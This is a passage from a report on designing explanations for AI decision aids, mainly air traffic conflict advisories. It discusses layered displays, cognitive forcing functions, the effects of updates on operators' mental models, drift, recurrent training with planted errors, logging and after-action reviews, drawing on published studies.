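An operator who had another action in mind may want to know why the system rejected it. *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency* (Luo, Du and Yang) tested a display that listed every available move in a treasure-hunting game, with the chance of each outcome and an expected score. For example, a square known to be free of dangers scored 250, and one that might contain a pit scored 133. In the study of 28 participants, the display made trust higher and better calibrated over time, and participants accepted more recommendations. A full list was easier to use in the game than it would be for a controller, because the game had only a few moves at each step and no urgent traffic.

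Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, developed a shorter form of comparison for people who supervise automated ships. Their software gives each possible route τ in a situation S a total cost:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

Each f is one kind of cost, such as the risk of collision, a breach of the navigation rules or a departure from the planned course. The software recommends the route with the lowest total. To explain why it prefers route A to route B, it looks for the cost that A reduces most:

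largest value of f(S, B) − f(S, A)

It then inserts a related measurement, such as the closest distance to the other ship, into a short prewritten sentence. The two airliners illustrate the method, with invented costs. The alternative is to slow the northbound aircraft to 450 knots, which would leave about 5 miles between them.

| Cost | Turn left | Slow down | Saving from turning |
|---|---|---|---|
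| Risk of collision | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Departure from the route | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Change of speed | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The largest saving is in the risk of collision, so the explanation would be "Turn left: 9 miles. Slow down: 5 miles." It doesn't mention that slowing down would keep the aircraft on its route. The method always selects a point in favour of the recommendation, so its explanations are accurate but one-sided. Including the recommendation's largest disadvantage ("leaves planned route") would add only three words and give the controller a fairer comparison.

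Jose and colleagues showed the display to four experienced ship's officers, who watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the software's manoeuvre. The officers found the comparisons useful for understanding the software's reasoning. They were less sure that they had enough information to make a decision, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. They could pause and rewind the videos, so the study didn't measure how the extra workload would affect officers in a real encounter.

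In one of the simpler encounters, an officer paid little attention to the explanation because the proposed path was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. But in an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers declined the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different one, which the software couldn't do. The opinions of four officers can't establish when explanations improve decisions, but they support letting operators ask for an explanation.

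### What to show by default and on request

Objective EXP-13 requires the company seeking approval to define how much detail explanations should contain. EASA wants the company to consider the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert. Too much detail takes effort to process, while too little may leave the user unable to understand the result.

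Trust is a less reliable guide to how much detail an explanation should give. EASA notes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who don't may ask for more. This is probably true, but someone who trusts a system too much may have the greatest need to see evidence against its advice. Designers should therefore not remove information just because users have stopped asking for it.

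A runway assistant for the control tower at Alicante, Spain, separates its explanations into layers. The software orders arrivals and departures to minimize their total time on the runway, and shows each aircraft's place in the sequence as a magenta number on the list that controllers already use. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) bases the layers on a psychological theory that people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in concrete detail.

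| Layer | Content | How controllers reach it | Intended reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Click | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | Expected runway time and the main reason for a change | Hold the pointer over the aircraft | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Data and steps behind the change | Click on the sequence number | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Record of all changes during the session | Open after operations | 1 to 5 minutes |

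For the second layer, the team considered several ways to explain an aircraft's place in the sequence and chose the simplest, which was to give the aircraft's expected time on the runway. If two aircraft swap places, the message also names the one that has moved ahead. Controllers wanted this kind of arrangement because they expected that at busy times they would need only the sequence and a brief explanation.

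The reading times are design targets. Venditti and colleagues tested early prototypes with controllers but did not report how long people took to read the layers or whether the layers improved their decisions. Even ten seconds can be too long, because in the earlier time budget, a controller with ten advisories in ten minutes had only six seconds to spare for each explanation.

Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the level of detail if the system has a function for doing so. EASA describes three ways to set it: the designer can choose a default, users can choose their own setting in advance, or the system can adapt it to circumstances within limits the designer has set.

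Letting people choose their own level of transparency may not help them much. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that greater transparency improved how accurately people used automation, but that letting them choose the level was no better than giving them a fixed one. People may not know in advance which information they will need. A company that offers customisation therefore still has to choose a good default.

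Automatic adaptation could spare busy operators from changing settings. Venditti and colleagues suggest that AI might eventually estimate a controller's mental load and adjust the level of detail to match, but they haven't tested this. If the estimate is wrong, the software could hide a reason just when the controller needs it, and the controller might not know whether the software had one. It would be safer to keep the basic advisory and all warnings the same and adapt only the optional detail.

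### Timing, format and placement

An explanation is more useful for a decision if it arrives while the operator can still choose a different action. The ship software therefore simulates the encounter in five-second steps to find when the ship will first leave its planned course. It can then show the manoeuvre and the explanation in advance. The simulation stops at a time limit because the further ahead it runs, the more likely it is that another ship will do something unexpected and make the explanation wrong. The four officers disagreed about when explanations should appear.

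Drivers in the studies described earlier preferred to hear the reason before the car acted. An explanation such as "left turn conflicts with third aircraft" is also more useful to a controller before they give an instruction than after. The full comparison of options can wait until after the action, when the operator can no longer use it to choose between them.

There is less evidence on whether to use text or graphics. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* and found support for natural language, speech, charts and animations as ways to build trust. Their review doesn't show which of these is quickest to read or best at exposing mistakes. In the maze experiments, people caught more errors with a drawn route than with written directions. A drawing is a sensible choice for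 anything with a position, such as a turn, while words or numbers are better for something like the age of a flight plan.

The order in which a graphic presents its information can also matter. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021) tested displays of a rerouting algorithm on ten participants. More detail improved their understanding. Starting from the algorithm's goal helped them most with questions about its strategy, while starting from its constraints seemed more useful for predicting its decisions. The traffic didn't move, so the results are more relevant to training than to a busy shift.

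An explanation should also be close to what it explains. The TAPAS controllers preferred their conflict table on the radar display, and pilots in the NASA study complained about opening too many menus to check a recommendation. The pilots wanted the relevant landing charts to appear automatically with the recommendation. The main display has limited space, however, so a second screen is a better place for long comparisons and records that nobody needs during a conflict.

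### Designs that make people stop and think

Even a well-placed explanation can't help someone who accepts the system's advice without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts this habit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The designs required people to ask for the advice, wait for it, or make their own decision before seeing it.

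The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the ordinary explanations did, especially among people who enjoy demanding thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chose its display by user satisfaction could reject the one that prevented the most errors.

Answering before seeing the advice can add little time. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people working under a countdown took 14 seconds longer per patient when they answered first, but they accepted less of the bad advice. If answering first also took a controller 14 seconds longer, the two airliners would pass about a quarter of a mile closer together. That would be acceptable with six minutes to go and a planned separation of 9 miles, but it might not be with one minute to go.

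The controller must also have enough time for the other advisories. In the earlier budget, seven advisories in ten minutes left 150 spare seconds, enough for a 14-second delay on each (98 seconds). Ten advisories left only 60 seconds, enough for four such delays. In busy periods, the software would have to reserve the delays for the few decisions where a mistake would be most serious.

The software should always show a conflict warning immediately, such as that two aircraft will pass 3 miles apart, but it could hold back its proposed turn for a few seconds while the controller thinks of a solution. This delay is better than an "Are you sure?" button, which people can learn to press automatically.

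A planning supervisor has time for a much longer pause. The supervisor could spend several minutes writing down a plan and the main reason for it before seeing the software's proposal to split tomorrow's busy sector.

### A conflict advisory in layers

The conflict software could combine these choices in the following display, which nobody has tested. The flight numbers and reading times are invented. Flight 214 is the northbound aircraft and flight 87 is the eastbound one.

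| When it appears | What the controller sees | Target reading time |
|---|---|---|
| With every ordinary advisory | "214 left 10°, behind 87. 6 min. 3 → 9 miles. No new conflict." | 3 seconds |
| When the controller opens the second layer | "Right 10°: 3 miles. Slow to 450 knots: 5 miles, stays on route. Flight plan 13:40." | 10 seconds |
| When the software departs from its usual strategy | "214 descend to 34,000 feet. 6 min. UNUSUAL: left turn conflicts with 52." | 5 seconds |

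Usually, the controller reads the first line of text next to the two aircraft on the radar display, where a thin drawn line also shows the proposed turn. The text contains the action, its effect and the time available. The phrase "Behind 87" in it is also a very short reason. A controller who agrees gives the instruction without opening anything else.

Another controller, who had planned to slow flight 214 down, opens the second layer. It shows that slowing down would keep the aircraft on its route but leave only 5 miles of separation, the legal minimum. The controller may still prefer a different solution, but now knows the benefit of the software's proposed turn.

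Suppose flight 52 is to the left of flight 214. In training, the controller learned that the software usually resolves a crossing conflict by turning the later aircraft behind the earlier one. A simple program can apply this rule to every conflict and compare the result with the software's actual proposal. Here they differ, so the software looks for the main disadvantage of the usual turn and displays it without being asked. This message corrects the controller's mental model on the one point where it would have led to a wrong prediction.

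In a busy ten minutes with ten advisories, the controller might see one such prompt and open the second layer twice. That would take about 25 of the 60 spare seconds, whereas opening the second layer for all ten advisories would take 100 seconds.

The prompts must also be rare enough for controllers to notice them. With 80 advisories in a shift, a prompt on 5% of them would appear four times. At 30%, it would appear 24 times, and controllers would probably begin to ignore it. A rate that high would also mean that the rule taught in training describes the software poorly, and instructors would need to teach a better one.

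For a single conflict, it may be enough to warn the controller when confidence in the advisory is unusually low. If several advisories arrive together, a confidence figure beside each could help the controller decide which to check first, as it helped the pilots in the NASA study. In either case, the developers have to verify that low-confidence advisories are wrong more often.

### Whether trained operators should always see the reasons

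This display has an important weakness. If the software calculates an ordinary left turn from an outdated flight plan, no prompt appears because the proposal follows the usual strategy. The controller could find the problem in the second layer but has no reason to open it.

An explanation on request helps only operators who know when to ask, and reliable automation makes it harder to know. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes how people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more dependable, which leaves them less prepared for its rare failures. It cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. An operator who also had to look for the system's reasons would need even longer. Keeping those reasons visible might not slow operators much, since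 the fuller displays in MAHALO and in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues caused no clear delay.

But people can ignore visible reasons too. The coding agent's testers could read each dangerous command in full and still approved most of them. Reasons can also reassure people without giving them anything to check. A permanent paragraph of reasons beside every advisory would also make the important figures harder to find.

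The case for always showing a fact is strongest when it is short and could reveal that the advice is wrong. A controller can read "Flight plan 13:40" in about a second and compare it with what they know, so it should move from the second layer to the first line. An explanation of how the algorithm weighed its options takes much longer to read and would rarely expose this kind of mistake, so it can remain available on request.

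Operators might get so used to seeing even the time of the flight plan that they stop noticing it. To find out, researchers could run the planted-error test described earlier with two versions of the display, one that always shows the time and one that shows it on request. They would need to compare the errors each group caught and how long each group took with ordinary advisories.

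## When knowledge from training no longer matches the system

The outdated flight plan could mislead even a controller who knows exactly how the software works. A more basic objection to offline transparency is that the controller may be wrong about how the software works. Operators who have stopped opening explanations may not notice the mistake, because a wrong mental model can feel as reliable as a correct one.

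Developers may update the software, or the traffic may no longer resemble what they trained the software on. Some failures are too rare to come up in a training course. Operators may also stop checking the system's advice after it has been good for years, or may never have understood the system as well as they thought.

### Updates that bring new mistakes

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when an AI system improves but starts making different mistakes. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Because the researchers had set the correct answers at random, workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, only which ones Marvin got wrong, such as all the blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could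 instead have the correct answer computed for them, but they earned nothing when they did.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed mistakes (for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares), and their results improved. For others, it also introduced new mistakes, and they did worse than people whose Marvin was not updated.

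For example, suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 of every 100 objects, and a worker who has learned the pattern accepts its advice on the other 80, earning 320 cents. The update cuts the mistakes to 15, but they all fall among those 80 objects. A worker who carries on as before accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents. Learning the new pattern would raise this to 340 cents.

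Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the example, C is 65/80, or 0.81. The researchers then trained real prediction models on 200 cases and again on 5,000. The second versions performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40, for a model that predicted deaths in hospital, to 0.76.

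The workers saw the result of every decision, which helped them relearn. A controller seldom finds out whether a rejected advisory would have worked, so relearning on the job would probably take longer.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses "update opacity" to mean people's inability to tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. A doctor might enter the same symptoms before and after an update and get two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, but the doctor may assume it is. The same problem can arise between two hospitals that update their copies separately, or when a controller moves to another control centre.

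### Drift and rare failures

Software can perform worse when its surroundings change, even if nobody modifies it. Hatherley describes how this may happen to a medical system after a hospital changes its record-keeping software, the local population changes, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts more people to see a doctor. For conflict software, the equivalents might be a new radar feed, more slow-climbing cargo aircraft, or airlines choosing different routes.

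Drift is hard to notice because the software still follows the rules that controllers learned. Controllers could predict its advisories as well as before, but those advisories would be wrong more often. Hatherley's argument is philosophical and includes no data on how long users take to notice drift.

Rare failures cause a different problem, because instructors can teach only the failures that somebody has found. Suppose one advisory in 5,000 fails in a particular way. A trainee who practises on 400 advisories has about a 92% chance of never seeing it. A controller who handles 80 advisories a shift would encounter it about once every 60 shifts, but it would occur about three times a day at a centre with 200 such controllers on duty daily. The centre could learn about the failure quickly if controllers reported it and someone compared the reports.

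### Long reliability and overestimated understanding

Complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. They missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch did well, so competing work seems to be part of the cause. The coding agent's testers showed a similar decline within one session, catching fewer dangerous commands after many routine requests.

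Trust can also outlast the conditions that justified it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people who have seen an AI do well on one task may keep their high expectations when the next task is quite different. Controllers might likewise trust a new version of their software because the old one was good.

Other operators were overconfident from the start. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. Their participants rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to write out how each one worked. The illusion was weaker for facts and procedures, so a controller may judge correctly that they know which button to press, yet overestimate how well they understand why the software prefers left turns.

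These studies did not involve people supervising automation, but the same thing could have happened in ARTIMATION, where controllers felt they understood the advice best when it came with the least explanation. An instructor can check for this by asking controllers to write down, step by step, how the software would handle a given conflict.

### The case against training only once

The National Academies expect that training people to keep accurate mental models will become harder, because AI systems can learn and change. Developers can also update conventional automation remotely, with little notice to the operator. An operator trained on last year's version would then still expect the system to behave as that version did.

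The committee cites Endsley and a US Air Force report for the view that real-time transparency matters more when systems learn, because operators' mental models will more often be outdated. It also cites Miller, who would instead move the information to quieter times. The committee expects people to need both displays and explanations.

Endsley argues convincingly against training people only once, but that argument doesn't show that a display can replace training. A display can show that the software is now proposing a climb, but a controller can't learn which climbs are likely to go wrong from a three-second message.

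How much retraining controllers need depends on how often the system changes. If each new version needs a half-hour briefing, quarterly updates would take two hours of a controller's time a year, and updates every other day would take about 90 hours. A system that learns continuously has no stable version to teach. An organisation that relies on offline transparency therefore has to limit how often its software changes.

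### Briefings on what changed

Hatherley considers giving users an "update card" after each change. It could list changes in accuracy, training data, known limits and biases. Hatherley doubts this would be enough, because a general summary doesn't explain why a particular output has changed, and reading it adds to the user's work.

Showing people examples may work better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered them a new version that better matched their corrections, but warned that it could be worse. Some participants watched the old and new versions on the board where they had made their corrections, while others watched them on the board where their scores differed most.

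When the new version was worse across a range of boards, people who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the greatest difference (p = 0.0002). Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations. A briefing that replays a familiar case could therefore satisfy controllers without showing them a harmful change.

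The participants were not experts and only had to choose the better version, whereas a controller has to work with whichever version the centre installs. The game's score also made it easy to find the most revealing board, but controllers may disagree about which of two safe solutions is better. For conflict software, the developers could instead run last month's traffic through both versions and pick out the conflicts where the advice differs. Controllers would predict the new advice for some of these, then see the actual advice and the reason for it.

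Developers can also make updates less disruptive. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the developer's training process put more weight on avoiding new mistakes. In tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting updates to individual users. This would be awkward in a control centre, where one controller hands traffic over to another and both need the software to behave the same way.

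### Warnings outside the system's limits

Briefings can't cover conditions that arise during a shift, so EASA asks for the system to automatically monitor its inputs (EXP-05) and its outputs and level of confidence (EXP-06 and EXP-07). The system should check that its inputs are within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed.

The distribution matters because a combination of inputs can be unusual even when each input is normal. For example, every aircraft in a sector might be flying at an ordinary speed and altitude, but the software's training data might contain no hour in which so many were climbing at once.

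The warnings under EXP-19 and the training under EXP-18 build on this monitoring. If the display shows "TRAFFIC OUTSIDE TESTED RANGE", controllers might have to stop using the proposed solutions under the procedure, treat the conflict list only as a second check, and ask the supervisor to limit the traffic entering the sector. They should practise this in a simulator, especially if years of using the software have weakened their skills, as some controllers fear.

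Monitoring also has limits. The software can be wrong with high confidence about traffic that looks ordinary. An update may change its behaviour in normal conditions without triggering a warning.

### Recurrent sessions with planted errors

Regular simulator sessions can test whether controllers still catch mistakes. The sessions should include both kinds of planted error described earlier, along with missing advisories, an out-of-limits warning and a few failures colleagues have reported since the last course.

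Controllers will be more alert if they expect errors. A session with four errors in 40 advisories has an error rate of 10%, whereas the rate at work might be 2% or less. Planting one error in some sessions and none in others would be more realistic. The centre could then learn little from one controller's result, but if 50 controllers each met two errors over a year, it would have 100 results and could see which kinds of error people tend to miss. These results would still come from a simulator, where controllers may perform better than on a quiet night shift.

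### What to record for later explanation

To explain an advisory the next day, someone needs to know what information the software and the controller had at the time. Under EXP-09, the company seeking approval should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA wants recording to start automatically by the time the system starts, and to continue for as long as the system is operating.

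The records let the organisation using the system monitor its safety, the developer look for drift and other problems, and investigators reconstruct an accident. For the first two purposes, the records should show when the system departed from its expected behaviour, how seriously, and whether such departures are becoming more common. Accident investigators may also need voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.

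For the conflict software, the record could contain the following.

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Radar positions and flight plans, as the software received them | Did the software have the right information? |
| Each advisory, with its time and confidence | What did it propose, and when? |
| The display, including any explanation the controller opened | What could the controller have known? |
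| The controller's response and radio calls | Did the controller accept, change or overlook the advice? |
| Results of the monitoring | Was the software within its limits? |
| Software version | Was it the version the controller had learned? |

EASA's guidance on EXP-09 doesn't mention the last item, but without it nobody can tell whether an update was involved. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way for hospitals to review failures involving AI, warns that the model version and logs may be unavailable, particularly when a vendor controls the tool. The explanation should also be saved as the controller saw it, because a newer version of the software might generate a different one.

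### An after-action review, step by step

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues adapted it for people assessing an AI agent. Their version has seven steps, and the reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision.

Suppose a controller accepted a left turn for flight 214, which then came within 4 miles of flight 52. The software had calculated flight 52's route from an outdated flight plan. The review might go as follows.

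| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will we do this review? | We'll replay eight advisories from the shift, to learn from them and not to assign blame |
| 2. Explain the objective | What is the software trying to achieve? | At least 7 miles of separation with little delay |
| 3. Review the expectation | What should have happened? | 214 passes behind 87, with no new conflict |
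| 4. Identify the events | What did happen? | 214 passed behind 87 but came within 4 miles of 52 |
| 5. Examine the cause | Why? | The software used a 13:40 flight plan for 52, which the controller had rerouted at 13:45 |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Would you let the software decide this? What should change? | Only with a current flight plan. Check the plan's time after rerouting any aircraft nearby |
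| 7. Learn from the whole session | What should we do differently? | Two other advisories also used old plans, so report the fault to the developers and brief the other controllers |

At step 5, the controller should suggest a cause before opening the software's explanation. Mai and colleagues used this order, which can expose a mistaken mental model. A controller who says "it must have expected 52 to descend" learns about their own understanding as well as the fault.

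### Evidence that reviews help

Good evidence supports debriefs in which people review human performance. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 individuals, teams or other groups. On average, those who held debriefs outperformed those who didn't by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

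Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, meaning a move from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, not scores that were a quarter higher. Debriefs with a facilitator had a larger effect (0.75) than those without one (0.25), but very few samples lacked a facilitator. Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random.

These people were reviewing their own work or their team's, and none of the results show that debriefs help anyone understand an AI system. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested that more directly in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They asked 65 people who knew strategy games but had no AI training to look for faults in an agent that played one. The agent's explanations contained ten faults, such as a prediction that a building would produce two soldiers in a round when it could produce only one. Everyone saw the same explanations, but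 only half of them followed the review process.

| Average per person | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The process clearly helped, but people who used it still missed about three quarters of the faults. They also had to answer more questions and finish each part of the explanation before moving on, so the benefit may have come from working more thoroughly. The researchers had told everyone that the agent would lose and that they should look for problems. A controller reviewing a shift that seemed normal would have less reason to be suspicious.

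In two other studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts, and they used the explanations to show that some of the agent's predictions were false. No study here tested whether people who had reviewed an agent supervised it better afterwards.

A centre also has to choose which decisions to review. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* notes that near-misses are more likely to be reviewed if clinicians recognise that AI was involved. The same bias could keep failures that controllers don't notice out of a review, so a review should include some advisories chosen at random. Somebody also has to act on the results, or the same faults will recur.

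### An update from turns to climbs

Suppose controllers learned in training that the conflict software proposes an altitude change only when something blocks the turn it usually proposes. The developers then find that small climbs cause less delay, and release a version that proposes them by default. For the two airliners at 35,000 feet, the advisory is now "214 climb to 36,000 feet. 6 min. No new conflict."

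A controller who hasn't heard about the update could misread this in several ways.

- **The reason.** The controller assumes that another aircraft is blocking the left turn. If the pilot of flight 214 says the aircraft is too heavy to climb, the controller may waste time looking for that traffic or try a right turn, which would leave only about 3 miles. The left turn was available all along.
- **The time available.** With three minutes left, a left turn would still have given about 6 miles. A heavy aircraft climbing at 300 feet a minute would gain at most 900 feet in that time, less than the 1,000 it needs.
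- **The likely mistakes.** The controller has learned to check advisories near thunderstorms, where the old version misjudged aircraft that were about to turn. The new version's mistakes mostly concern aircraft that climb slowly.

The update could therefore do harm even if it makes the software more accurate. Suppose the old version was wrong in 5 advisories out of 100, and the controller caught 4 of those errors. The new version is wrong in only 3, but the controller doesn't know where to look and catches none, so missed errors rise from 1 to 3.

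The compatibility score might not reveal the problem. It is based on whether each version's advice is right, so replacing a turn with a climb does not lower the score if both would resolve the conflict. The developers would also need to measure how often the new version gives different advice.

| Remedy | Would it catch the problem? |
|---|---|
| Briefing on conflicts where the versions differ | Yes, before the first shift. It would correct the reason and the time available, and the likely mistakes if the developers know about them |
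| Out-of-limits warning | Probably not, because the traffic and data are normal |
| Simulator session with planted errors | Yes, if it includes a climb that the aircraft can't complete in time |
| After-action review | Yes, but only after controllers have used the new version on real traffic |

Controllers should get the briefing first, then a short simulator session before they use the new version. The live display could be a backup for anyone who misses the briefing. But if the developers update the rule behind the display's "UNUSUAL" mark along with the software, climbs will no longer count as unusual, and the mark will disappear when the controller needs it.

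The National Academies suggest explaining changes by comparison with what people already understand. The display could compare each advisory with the version that the particular controller last trained on. A controller who missed the briefing would see "214 climb to 36,000 feet. CHANGED: climbs now preferred. Left turn also clear." The extra words would disappear once the controller completed the briefing.
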